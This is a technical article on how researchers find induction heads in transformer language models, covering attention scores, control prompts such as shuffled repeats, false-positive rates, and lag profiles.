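# Control prompts and false positives in the search for attention heads

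## What a search for attention heads measures

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them, so researchers looking for the heads behind a particular behaviour usually start with a search. They run the model on a prompt designed to produce the behaviour, record where every head attends, and rank the heads by how closely their attention follows an expected pattern. When the behaviour involves repetition, such as continuing a sequence from earlier in the text, they use a prompt that contains the same tokens twice and score each head by how much of its attention goes back to the first copy.

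Different kinds of attention heads can score well on the same prompt. Control prompts help distinguish them. They otherwise match the original prompts but lack the structure that the head should detect, so if a head still scores well on them, its score depends on something else. To know what the controls must rule out, we first need to know exactly what the search measures, which is less than people often infer from its results.

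### Attention weights and the two halves of a head

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Raising a token's logit makes that token more likely to be next.

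A head connects positions. The position doing the reading is the query position $i$. The positions it can read from, which are $i$ itself and everything before it, are the key positions $j$. The head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the vector at $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from the vector at each $j$, and the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

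where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This operation, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights of each query sum to 1. So attention is a share of a fixed total. A head can't put most of its weight on two positions at once, and it can't attend to nothing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found heads that attend to a special start token at the beginning of the prompt whenever there is no earlier match. The head moves very little from a resting place like that, so a large attention weight does not always mean that much information has moved.

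What a head moves is a separate matter from where it attends. Elhage and colleagues split each head into a QK part (query and key), which sets the attention weights, and an OV part (output and value), which sets what an attended position contributes. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed output-value matrix, the head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

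to the vector at position $i$. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, put the division briefly: the QK matrix captures where information comes from, the OV matrix what information it is. Two heads with identical attention weights can therefore have opposite effects, one raising the logit of the token it attends to and the other lowering it. A search that ranks heads by attention alone tests only the QK half.

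### The repeated prompt and its three scores

The standard prompt is a block of $n$ random tokens repeated once, $x_1 \dots x_n\, x_1 \dots x_n$, usually preceded by a start token at position 0. Running the model once on this prompt gives a matrix of attention weights for each head, with one row per query. For a query at position $i$ in the second block, the token's earlier copy is at position $i-n$, and the token after that copy is at $i-n+1$. Three averages over the matrix measure three attention patterns.

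The previous-token score measures attention to the position just before:

$$P = \frac{1}{2n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

The previous-occurrence score measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n}$$

The successor score, which most papers call the prefix-matching score or the induction score, measures attention to the token that came after that earlier copy:

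$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n-1} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

The successor sum stops one query early because the final token's target, at position $n+1$, would fall outside the first copy.

Take $n = 5$ and the prompt A B C D E A B C D E, with the start token at position 0. The queries in the second copy have these targets:

| Query | Previous token | Previous occurrence | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
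| 6 (A) | 5 (E) | 1 (A) | 2 (B) |
| 7 (B) | 6 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (C) |
| 8 (C) | 7 (B) | 3 (C) | 4 (D) |
| 9 (D) | 8 (C) | 4 (D) | 5 (E) |
| 10 (E) | 9 (D) | 5 (E) | not scored |

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.70, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75 on the four successor targets. Its successor score is 3.00/4 = 0.75. It puts 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 on the five previous-occurrence targets, so its previous-occurrence score is 0.40/5 = 0.08. It also puts 0.04 on the previous token at every query, so its previous-token score is 0.04. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would get a successor score of about 0.12 on a prompt this short. Because the attention weights at each query sum to 1, the first head's high successor score also limits its previous-occurrence score.

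The previous-occurrence and successor targets are one column apart in the matrix, and it is easy to measure the wrong one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the search standard, makes this mistake easier because it describes the target in two conflicting ways. It defines prefix matching as attention to earlier tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", then explains this as attention to the token that induction would predict next. For the second B in the example, the literal definition picks out position 1, the A before the first B, while the explanation picks out position 3, the C after it. Only the explanation fits the rest of the paper's account, and the successor formula follows it.

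### Prefix matching, copying and the choice of random tokens

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Given A B … A, an induction head attends to B and makes B more probable as the next token. They tested these two conditions separately. To test the first, called prefix matching, they built a prompt from a start token and four copies of a block of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common tokens. They then averaged each head's attention from a token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. A token in the last block has three such successors, so its attention can be split among them. The two-copy prompt in later papers has only one successor to measure for each repeated token, which makes the formula simpler.

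The copying test measures the OV half, using 25 random tokens with no repeated block. Olsson and colleagues took what the head adds to the vector at each position, converted it directly into effects on the logits, subtracted the mean, and set negative values to zero so that only increases counted. They then computed the share of the total increase, across all the tokens in the sample, that went to the token the head was attending to. They rescaled this share to a score from −1, where the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the logit of the attended token. They averaged both scores over ten examples.

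A head can meet one of the two conditions without the other. Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads in their models with more than 16 layers that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, and they did not count these as induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers more recent evidence that attention is only half of what makes an induction head. It describes a method for finding the training examples that promote induction heads, and the method performed worse when a prefix-matching score from the QK half alone replaced the measure of the whole head.

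The search uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head can attend to the right word for the wrong reason. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in a one-layer model copy, and that they attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next based on common word pairs. Such a head might attend from a second "Barack" to an earlier "Obama" because the two words often appear together in the training data, not because "Obama" followed "Barack" earlier in the prompt. In a random sequence, the token after A is no more likely than any other token to be commonly paired with A, so neither meaning nor familiar pairs can explain a high average score. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues call random repeats "likely the hardest test" for an induction head.

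The randomness works only on average, though, because a random draw will sometimes put "blue" before "sky". *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) raises this pair as a problem for a related experiment on which tokens a model recalls, and averages the results over 5,000 random orderings to reduce the effect of such pairs. Random tokens also don't remove the repetition or the features that come with it, such as the constant distance between the two copies, and other kinds of head can respond to those.

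The search has changed little since 2022. Bajaj and colleagues applied the successor formula above to 1,000 common tokens repeated twice, then removed heads in order of score to see how the models' recall changed. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, applied the same formula to a start token and 50 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and averaged the results over 40 sequences. They identified the top-scoring heads as induction heads by this score alone, without a separate copying test.

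Ranking heads by score always produces a top ten, whether those heads score 0.9 or 0.09. A threshold avoids this problem, but is hard to carry over from one paper to another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports prefix-matching and copying scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and finds that seven heads pass its thresholds on both. (It used the scores to show that another group of heads were not induction heads.) For the same model, Bajaj and colleagues report a mean successor score of 0.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, and they note that most heads score about alike. Attention spread evenly over their much longer prompt would give a score of about 0.0007. The stricter test in the first paper explains its small count, but it is hard to believe that nearly every head in the model is doing induction.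 A difference in how the two groups computed or averaged the scores seems more likely. Either way, a cut-off of 0.3 would mean quite different things in the two papers.

### How two heads can produce induction

The successor pattern is hard for a single layer to produce. At the second A, the head has to attend to B because B followed the first A. But the attention weight depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and before the first layer, the vector at B represents only B and its place in the sequence. Olsson and colleagues say this is why induction heads depend on an earlier layer, and why ordinary one-layer models don't have them.

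Elhage and colleagues worked out how the help arrives in small models made only of attention layers. In the prompt A B C D E A B C D E, it goes as follows:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before. At position 2 it reads A and adds information to the vector there, which now represents "B, preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these enriched vectors. The key at position 2 carries "preceded by A".
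3. At position 6, the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry "preceded by A". The match at position 2 gives a high attention weight.
4. The OV part of the induction head copies the token identity from position 2 and raises the logit of B.

K-composition occurs when one head's keys depend on another head's output. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that produce a specified behaviour.

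Elhage and colleagues describe this as the minimal way to build an induction head, and they mention others. The earlier head can attend further back than one token, so that the later head matches a longer stretch. In models that store position information in the same vectors, one head can, roughly speaking, pick up the position of the earlier copy while another attends one place beyond it. The minimal account is incomplete even for the small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions remained. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to the start token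 and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

### Two definitions of an induction head

"Induction head" thus has two definitions. The behavioural definition covers any head that passes the prefix-matching and copying tests on repeated random tokens, while the mechanistic definition covers only heads that work as the second member of the circuit above. Olsson and colleagues say they chose the behavioural definition because analysing weights is much more complicated in large models, which also contain other kinds of layers. They did compare the two in small attention-only models, where the prefix-matching score correlates well with a weight-based measure of how strongly a head matches tokens through previous-token heads. This supports inferring the mechanism from the behaviour in those models,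 but isn't enough on its own to justify the same inference in large models.

The score is weak evidence of a head's mechanism. In the repeated block, the second A follows E, while the first A follows the start token, so the match at the second A is only one token long. At the second B, two tokens match (A B), at the second C three, and so on. Only the first scored query therefore tests a one-token match. With 50 tokens per block there are 49 scored queries, so a head that needed a two-token match, and attended perfectly when it had one, would score 48/49, or 0.98. A head of the minimal kind, which needs only a one-token match, would score 1. These scores are too close to tell the two heads apart in a ranking, even though the heads need different circuits.

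This difference also matters outside toy models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in a seven-billion-parameter model reading prose. After adjustment for distance, a position that followed a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as one that followed a one-token match, and a position that followed a three-token match received even more. A mechanism that compares only one preceding token would not produce this increase on its own.

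A second gap is between a head's behavior on random tokens and its behavior on other text. A head that continues repeated sequences on random text may also do other things on ordinary text, which has more structure to use. Olsson and colleagues show that some heads that pass their tests also help with translation. These heads attend to the word in the source sentence that should be translated next, even when the two languages have different word orders.

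The behavioural definition is clear and easy to apply, but behavioural evidence alone does not establish a mechanism. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) conflates the two when it presents prefix matching on random sequences as a "proxy for mechanistically identifying induction heads". A working two-head circuit will normally produce a high successor score, but a high score is compatible with several circuits. Without a copying test, it is also compatible with heads that suppress the attended token.

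### Positive prompts, control prompts and two kinds of error

A positive prompt contains the structure that the candidate head should detect. For an induction head, A B C D E A B C D E is a positive prompt because each token in the second half appeared earlier, followed by the token that should come next. A control prompt lacks this structure but otherwise matches the positive prompt. The standard search uses only positive prompts, so it can show that a head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence when the sequence repeats, but not that the repetition causes it to do so.

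A false positive is a head that passes the search without doing what the researchers were looking for, so the same head can be a false positive in one search and not in another. Heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores are false positives in a search for induction heads, but not in a search for heads that match prefixes. If induction heads are defined by their behaviour, a head that matches and copies through a circuit other than the two-head mechanism is a true positive. It is a false positive if the researchers claim to have found that mechanism.

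A false negative is the opposite error, in which a head does the job but fails the test. Olsson and colleagues found that without the start token, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low on the random sequences. They don't explain the effect, but it may come from removing the token that such heads attend to when they find no match. A low score, including one on a control, can therefore reflect how the prompt was constructed.

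## Why attention to an earlier occurrence is not specific evidence

The search produces false positives because it relies on an inference that researchers seldom write out in full:

1. On prompts with repeated tokens, this head attends to the earlier occurrence.
2. A head in circuit C would do that.
3. Therefore this head is in circuit C.

Even if heads in C attend to earlier occurrences, a head that does so may not belong to C, just as a fever doesn't establish measles even though measles causes fever. The inference also requires that heads outside C rarely attend to earlier occurrences, and a search that uses only positive prompts gives no evidence of that.

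In at least one well-studied model, a search for attention to an earlier token and its surroundings would find more than one kind of head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It describes a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the token after it. Both supply the information that "John" has already appeared, which later heads use to avoid copying "John" at the end of the sentence. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tests the same circuit on altered prompts, also describes the two kinds of head as serving a similar function.

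Finding the right kind of head doesn't show which circuit it belongs to either. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that duplicate-token and induction heads are also used in a second task, in which the model has to name the colour of an object. The attention pattern is the same as in the task with Mary and John, and only the later heads' use of it differs. In the colour task, they use the repeated object word to find the token to copy, whereas in the task with Mary and John they use the repeated name to find the token to ignore.

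### Most high scorers can be false positives

How badly the inference fails depends on how rare the target heads are. Let $T$ mean that a head is of the target type and $H$ that it gets a high score. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a high-scoring head is a target:

$$P(T \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(H \mid T)\,P(T) + P(H \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Suppose that four of them are targets, and that 90% of targets and 15% of the other 140 heads get a high score. These numbers are invented, but four is a realistic count. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four induction heads, three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. On average, the search would find 3.6 targets and 21 other heads, so the probability that a high-scoring head is a target would be 3.6/24.6, or about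 15%. This is about five times the starting probability of 2.8%, so the score is informative, but about 85% of high-scoring heads would be false positives.

Making the test more sensitive barely helps. Even if every target head passed, the probability that a high-scoring head is a target would rise only to 16%. Lowering the pass rate among the other heads helps much more. If that rate fell below about 2.6%, a high-scoring head would be more likely than not to be a target, and at 1% the probability would be 72%.

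Running more prompts of the same kind won't bring the rate down very far. It averages out accidents of the random draw, but most false positives are not accidents. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy on the thousandth repeated prompt for the same reason as on the first. The pass rate among non-targets is an average over the kinds of head that the model contains,

$$P(H \mid \neg T) = \sum_k P(H \mid k)\,P(k \mid \neg T),$$

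where $k$ runs over the other kinds. To lower it, researchers need a prompt on which those kinds of head behave differently from the target.

### Rival heads and the patterns they predict

Take the prompt A B C D E A B C D E again, with the start token at position 0, and look at the second B, at position 7. At least six kinds of head could attend to something in the first copy from there:

| Kind of head | Where it attends from the second B | Previous-occurrence score | Successor score | Effect on the logit of C |
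|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | First B, position 2 | High | Low | None required |
| Induction | First C, position 3 | Low | High | Raises it |
| Fixed-distance | A set number of positions back | High if the distance is 5 | High if the distance is 4 | Varies |
| Broad-prefix | All earlier positions | Low | Low | Varies |
| Token-favouring | Certain tokens, wherever they are | Varies with the tokens | Varies with the tokens | Varies |
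| Copy-suppressing | First C, position 3 | Low | High | Lowers it |

Duplicate-token and induction heads are easy to tell apart if the search measures attention to the exact target token. To check their circuit, Wang and colleagues repeated blocks of 100 random tokens and computed three attention scores for every head. Two of their three duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, and two of their four induction heads were among the top five for attention to the token after it. A search can confuse the two types if it counts attention anywhere near the earlier copy, or if its formula reads the wrong column of the attention matrix.

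A duplicate-token head can also be part of an induction circuit. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a position-based alternative to the minimal circuit, in which the duplicate-token head supplies the position of the earlier copy to the induction head's query (Q-composition). If C is a circuit of that kind, the duplicate-token head belongs to it, although it is not an induction head itself. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the queries of GPT-2 small's induction heads at the repeated name and found no significant effect, so in that circuit the duplicate-token heads seem to work in parallel with the induction heads.

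A fixed-distance head needs no match between tokens, but it can score perfectly if its distance happens to fit the length of the block. The broad-prefix head scores low on both exact targets but does well if the search counts attention to any part of the first copy. With a start token and blocks of 50, a head that attends evenly puts an average of 68% of its attention on the first copy.

Token-favouring heads are harder to identify because their scores depend on the words in the prompt. A head that attends to names will attend to an earlier "John" whether or not the current token is "John", and in a sentence that contains only one name, this looks the same as detecting the repetition. This dependence can also cause a search to miss a head. Wang and colleagues describe one, L0H10 (layer 0, head 10, counting both from zero), that attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a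 repeated name. On other text it mostly attends to the current token, and it did not stand out on their random sequences.

Copy-suppressing heads, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small, differ from induction heads in their output. In Wang and colleagues' test on repeated random tokens, the heads that lower the logit of the correct name in the Mary-and-John task also lowered the logit of the correct next token.

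### An indexing error and the corrected ranking

One programmer's unreviewed personal project, a replication on GPT-2 small, shows what can happen when the code reads the wrong column. The project aimed to recover five heads that earlier work had identified as induction heads, and its first version reported finding all five.

On the standard prompt, with blocks of $N$ tokens, the code scored each query $q$ in the second copy by its attention to the previous occurrence, at position $q-N$, instead of the token after it, at $q-N+1$. With $N = 5$ and positions counted from 0, the second B is at position 6. The code measured its attention to position $6-5 = 1$, the first B, instead of position 2, the first C. So the project ranked heads by duplicate-token attention and labelled the result as induction.

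The software tests didn't catch this because the programmer had written them from the same wrong formula. He noticed the error while writing an explanation of the method, when his worked example didn't match his description of what an induction head does. He then added a test that gives the scoring function an artificial attention pattern concentrated on the old target and checks that the score is zero. The correct offset also depends on the prompt. If one token separates the two copies, everything in the second copy moves one place to the right, and $q-N$ becomes the successor.

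The table below lists the ten highest scores from the corrected formula with blocks of 32 tokens. The last column gives each head's role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Name mover heads copy a name to the output, backup heads take over if researchers remove the name movers, and negative heads make the name they attend to less likely as the output.

| Rank | Head | Successor score | Role in the Mary-and-John circuit |
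|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L5H5 | 0.93 | Induction |
| 2 | L7H10 | 0.90 | None |
| 3 | L6H9 | 0.89 | Induction |
| 4 | L5H1 | 0.86 | None |
| 5 | L7H2 | 0.81 | None |
| 6 | L10H7 | 0.55 | Negative name mover |
| 7 | L10H1 | 0.50 | Backup name mover |
| 8 | L9H9 | 0.49 | Name mover |
| 9 | L9H6 | 0.47 | Name mover |
| 10 | L5H0 | 0.44 | None |

The five known induction heads ranked highest, with a clear gap below them. This is a good result for a search for heads that continue repeated sequences. But if the goal is to find the induction heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, three of the five are false positives, at least if Wang and colleagues' list is complete. It may not be, since they report that their circuit fails the hardest of their completeness tests. The circuit's other two induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, are missing from the top ten. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" because their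 attention to the token after the first "John" is weak or mixed with attention to other tokens.

The wrong formula reported the right heads, which is odd because a head that puts 93% of its attention on the successor has little left for the previous occurrence. On the corrected run's prompts, L5H5 could have scored at most about 0.11 under the old formula, and L7H2 at most about 0.22. The write-up doesn't explain how all five heads still counted as recovered. Perhaps most of the other heads scored even lower, since a head can rank near the top with very little attention. In any case, agreement with a published list did not show that the score measured what the programmer thought it did.

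### What a lag profile adds

A single score records attention at one offset. A lag profile records it at every offset around the earlier occurrence. In the notation used for the other scores, with blocks of $n$ tokens, the average attention at lag $\ell$ is

$$L(\ell) = \frac{1}{n-2|\ell|}\sum_{s=|\ell|+1}^{n-|\ell|} a_{n+s,\;s+\ell}$$

Lag 0 is the earlier copy, so $L(0)$ equals the previous-occurrence score. Lag +1 is the token after it, so $L(1)$ is the successor score without its first query. Negative lags are the tokens before the earlier copy.

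Two invented heads with the same successor score show why the rest of the profile matters:

| Lag | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Head Y | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Head X attends selectively to the successor, the token right after the earlier occurrence, but puts most of its attention elsewhere, perhaps on the start token. Head Y attends to the tokens around the earlier occurrence, and most strongly to the earlier occurrence itself. Both would count as induction heads under a cut-off of 0.25 on the successor score.

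Ji-An and colleagues computed profiles of this form for the heads of GPT-2 small, using 100 common tokens repeated once and lags from −5 to +5. The induction heads' profiles were raised at +1 and at neighbouring lags, more so after the earlier occurrence than before it. Similarly, people who have just recalled one word from a list tend to recall a nearby word next, usually a later one. Ji-An and colleagues fitted a standard model of human recall to each head's profile. The model fitted the induction heads well, but it also fitted a duplicate-token head, so a close fit is no more specific than the successor score, although the position of the peak does separate the two kinds of head.

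These profiles use the raw scores that go into the softmax, which makes the neighbouring lags look more important than they are. A difference of 3 between two raw scores becomes a ratio of about 20 between the attention weights, so a head can have a broad hump in its raw profile and still put nearly all its attention on one token.

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and plotted profiles over a much wider range, with 500 tokens in each block. Most heads had some structure. In the models trained on Wikipedia text, heads in early layers favoured the most recent or the earliest tokens, while many in later layers combined a preference for recent tokens with a bump around the earlier occurrence. A preference for recent tokens can distort a comparison between two lags because the token at lag +1 is one position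 closer to the query than the token at lag 0. A head that favours nearby tokens therefore gets a slightly higher successor score than previous-occurrence score without matching anything. To remove this effect, Mistry and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profile more than 50 positions away from the earlier occurrence and subtracted it. The remaining attention declined over about three tokens after the earlier occurrence, with no similar gradual decline before it.

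A profile from a prompt with two equal blocks can't rule out a fixed-distance head. On such a prompt every lag corresponds to one distance from the query, so a head that always attends $n-1$ positions back has a perfect peak at +1.

Researchers also plot lag profiles of a model's output, which are easy to confuse with profiles of attention. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each listed word as the next token. In the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, the probability peaked at lag +1, as it would if the model were continuing the sequence. In base Mistral, it peaked at lag 0, the word the model had just read. Yet base Mistral had the highest average successor score of all the models tested, 0.54 against 0.45 for base Gemma, even though it gave the correct successor a probability of only about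 0.0006, compared with about 0.07 for Gemma.

If the attention averages are sound, high successor attention across a model's heads doesn't ensure that the model predicts the successor, because other heads may counteract its effect. When Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen heads with lower successor scores from base Mistral, the model's peak moved from lag 0 to lag +1.

### One pattern under several names

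Heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token have no settled name. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads, while Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, call them self-finding heads. Hiraoka and Inui count a head as self-finding if more than half of its attention goes to earlier tokens identical to the current one, and as an induction head if more than half goes to the tokens that should come next, so no head can meet both conditions at the same query.

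Hiraoka and Inui applied these definitions to repetitive text that the models had generated themselves. They mainly studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, between the attention layers, that become more active as a text repeats itself. The two kinds of head differed in how closely their locations matched those of the neurons. In Gemma-2B, the layers with the most of these neurons included two that also had many induction heads, and one of the two had many self-finding heads as well. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the neurons did not line up closely with the induction heads, but some of their early peaks coincided with peaks in self-finding heads. A search that pooled the two kinds of head would have hidden this difference. However, this evidence only compares layers and does not show that either kind of head drives the neurons.

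The most misleading name is "anti-induction", which *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) gives to one of its scores. The paper's glossary defines anti-induction as backward copying, where the model sees a repeated token and predicts the token that came before its earlier occurrence. But the formula for the score measures attention to the earlier occurrence itself, which makes it the previous-occurrence score. A possible rationale is that, in a sequence A B … B, a previous-token head may have already added information about A to the vector at the first B, so a later head could attend there and read off A. However, a duplicate-token head would get the same high score without copying anything backwards, so the score doesn't distinguish the two.

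Readers may also confuse "anti-induction" with copy suppression, which Sabry and Belz list as a separate behaviour. A head that suppresses copying can have a high successor score and a low "anti-induction" score.

They trained small models on ordinary text mixed with short random sequences, some of them followed by a reversed copy, and found that anti-induction scores stayed near zero, with a peak of about 0.04. The score measures attention to earlier copies of the current token, so hardly any attention went to those copies on their test prompts. The result is weaker evidence about backward copying, because a head that attended directly to the preceding token, at lag −1, would also have scored near zero.

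## Shuffled repeats

On an intact repeat, where the second copy of the block has the same order as the first, a head that counts positions can attend to the same place as one that matches tokens. Changing the order of the second copy separates them. The prompt becomes

$$x_1 \dots x_n\; x_{\pi(1)} \dots x_{\pi(n)}$$

where the $x$ are all different and $\pi$ is a random permutation of the numbers 1 to $n$, with every order equally likely. With a start token at position 0, the token at position $n+s$ is $x_{\pi(s)}$, and its earlier copy is at position $\pi(s)$.

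Shuffling the second copy changes only the order of its tokens, so each one still has exactly one earlier occurrence. The first copy is unchanged, and because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, the model computes the same vectors for it in the intact and shuffled prompts. Any change in a head's attention to the first copy must therefore come from the second.

Shuffling changes the order of the tokens, and so changes the distance from a token to its earlier copy. On the intact prompt, this distance is always $n$. On the shuffled prompt, it is $n+s-\pi(s)$, which still averages $n$ but can be anything from 1 to $2n-1$. With blocks of 50, its standard deviation is about 20.

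Shuffling also makes the next token much harder to predict, though still easier than if the second copy were new. A model that remembers which tokens were in the first copy, but not their order, can rule out those that have already reappeared. If $k$ are left, it can give each a probability of $1/k$. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) make this point in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, about an experiment in which a list of nouns appears twice in a short story. The second list was identical to the first, a permutation of it, or a list of new nouns. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each noun, and divided the average for the second list by the average for the first. For GPT-2 small and lists of ten unrelated nouns, the median ratio was 2% for identical lists, 58% for permuted lists and 96% for new ones. Repeating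 the nouns therefore helped GPT-2 even in the wrong order, but much more in the right order. Longer lists raised the ratio only when the order was permuted, as expected from the $1/k$ argument.

Armeni and colleagues also scrambled the query and key weights in every layer of GPT-2. For identical lists of ten related nouns, the figure rose from 3% to 90%. Permuted lists now gave the same result as identical ones, so the damaged model could no longer use the order of the nouns. This ties the effect to attention in general, but the experiment measured the model's output and doesn't identify the heads responsible.

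### Two scores for the same prompt

To apply the control to heads, researchers have to decide what counts as the successor on a shuffled prompt. Published formulas often specify it by position. Bajaj and colleagues use position $i-n+1$ for a query at position $i$, and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with blocks of 50. Both papers call this position the successor, which is correct on the intact repeats they used. Wang and colleagues instead define their score as attention to whatever follows the current token's first occurrence. The two definitions give the same score on an intact repeat but different scores on a shuffled one.

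The token-matched score follows each token to its earlier copy and then moves one place to the right:

$$S_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s:\,\pi(s)\neq n} a_{n+s,\;\pi(s)+1}$$

The fixed-position score keeps the key positions of the intact prompt:

$$S_{\text{position}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1} a_{n+s,\;s+1}$$

Each sum skips the one query whose target would fall outside the first copy. For the token-matched score, this is the query with token $x_n$, wherever it falls after the shuffle.

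Take the block A B C D E and the shuffled second copy D A E C B:

| Query | Earlier copy | Token-matched target | Fixed-position target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (D) | 4 | 5 (E) | 2 (B) |
| 7 (A) | 1 | 2 (B) | 3 (C) |
| 8 (E) | 5 | not scored | 4 (D) |
| 9 (C) | 3 | 4 (D) | 5 (E) |
| 10 (B) | 2 | 3 (C) | not scored |

A minimal induction head works here as it does on the intact prompt. At position 6, its query matches a key that carries "preceded by D". The previous-token head has written that information at position 5, so the induction head attends to E and raises E's logit. This prediction is wrong because the next token is A, but the match contains no information about the next token. The head's token-matched score is 4/4 and its fixed-position score is 0/4. A head that always attends four positions back has a token-matched score of 0/4 and a fixed-position score of 4/4.

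### What each kind of head should do

The table below gives the expected scores, calculated from the definitions, of idealised heads on blocks of 50 tokens. Each head except the last puts all its attention on its target, or on the start token if there is no match. The last head spreads its attention evenly. The previous-occurrence scores use the token's actual earlier copy, at position $\pi(s)$.

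| Head | Successor, intact | Successor, shuffled, token-matched | Successor, shuffled, fixed-position | Previous occurrence, intact | Previous occurrence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, one-token match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction, two-token match | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy-suppressing, one-token match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-distance, 49 back | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
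| Fixed-distance, 50 back | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even attention | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Most of the 0.02 values are $1/n$ or very close to it. The token-matched and fixed-position targets coincide only when a shuffled token lands in its original place in the block, which happens with probability $1/n$. So the head that looks 49 positions back attends to the token-matched target in about one of every 50 queries, and the one-token induction head attends to the fixed-position target equally rarely.

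Whether a genuine induction head should lose its score when the repeat is shuffled depends on the scoring method. With fixed-position scoring, the one-token induction head falls to 0.02, while the head that attends 49 positions back stays at 1. With token-matched scoring, a genuine head should keep its score because it is still matching tokens, and a researcher who expects it to drop will misclassify both heads. Either expectation can sound reasonable once the results are in, so researchers need to write down their prediction before running the control, including the scoring target and the score each kind of head should get.

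Code written for intact repeats will normally compute the fixed-position score on a shuffled prompt without warning. If the recorded prediction was a score near 1, every genuine one-token induction head will look like a false positive.

Token-matched scoring is the better main test because it requires the head to attend to a particular place, whereas a head could also get a low fixed-position score if it stopped working on shuffled prompts for an unrelated reason. But both scores come from the same attention weights, so reporting them together takes almost no extra computation, and it helps explain a drop in the token-matched score. A head whose token-matched score drops might be counting positions or might need a longer match. If its fixed-position score stays high, it is counting positions. If both scores are low, it more likely needs a longer match. With blocks of this length, the two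 targets differ at almost every query, and the weights at each query sum to 1, so both scores can't be near 1 unless something is wrong, probably in the code.

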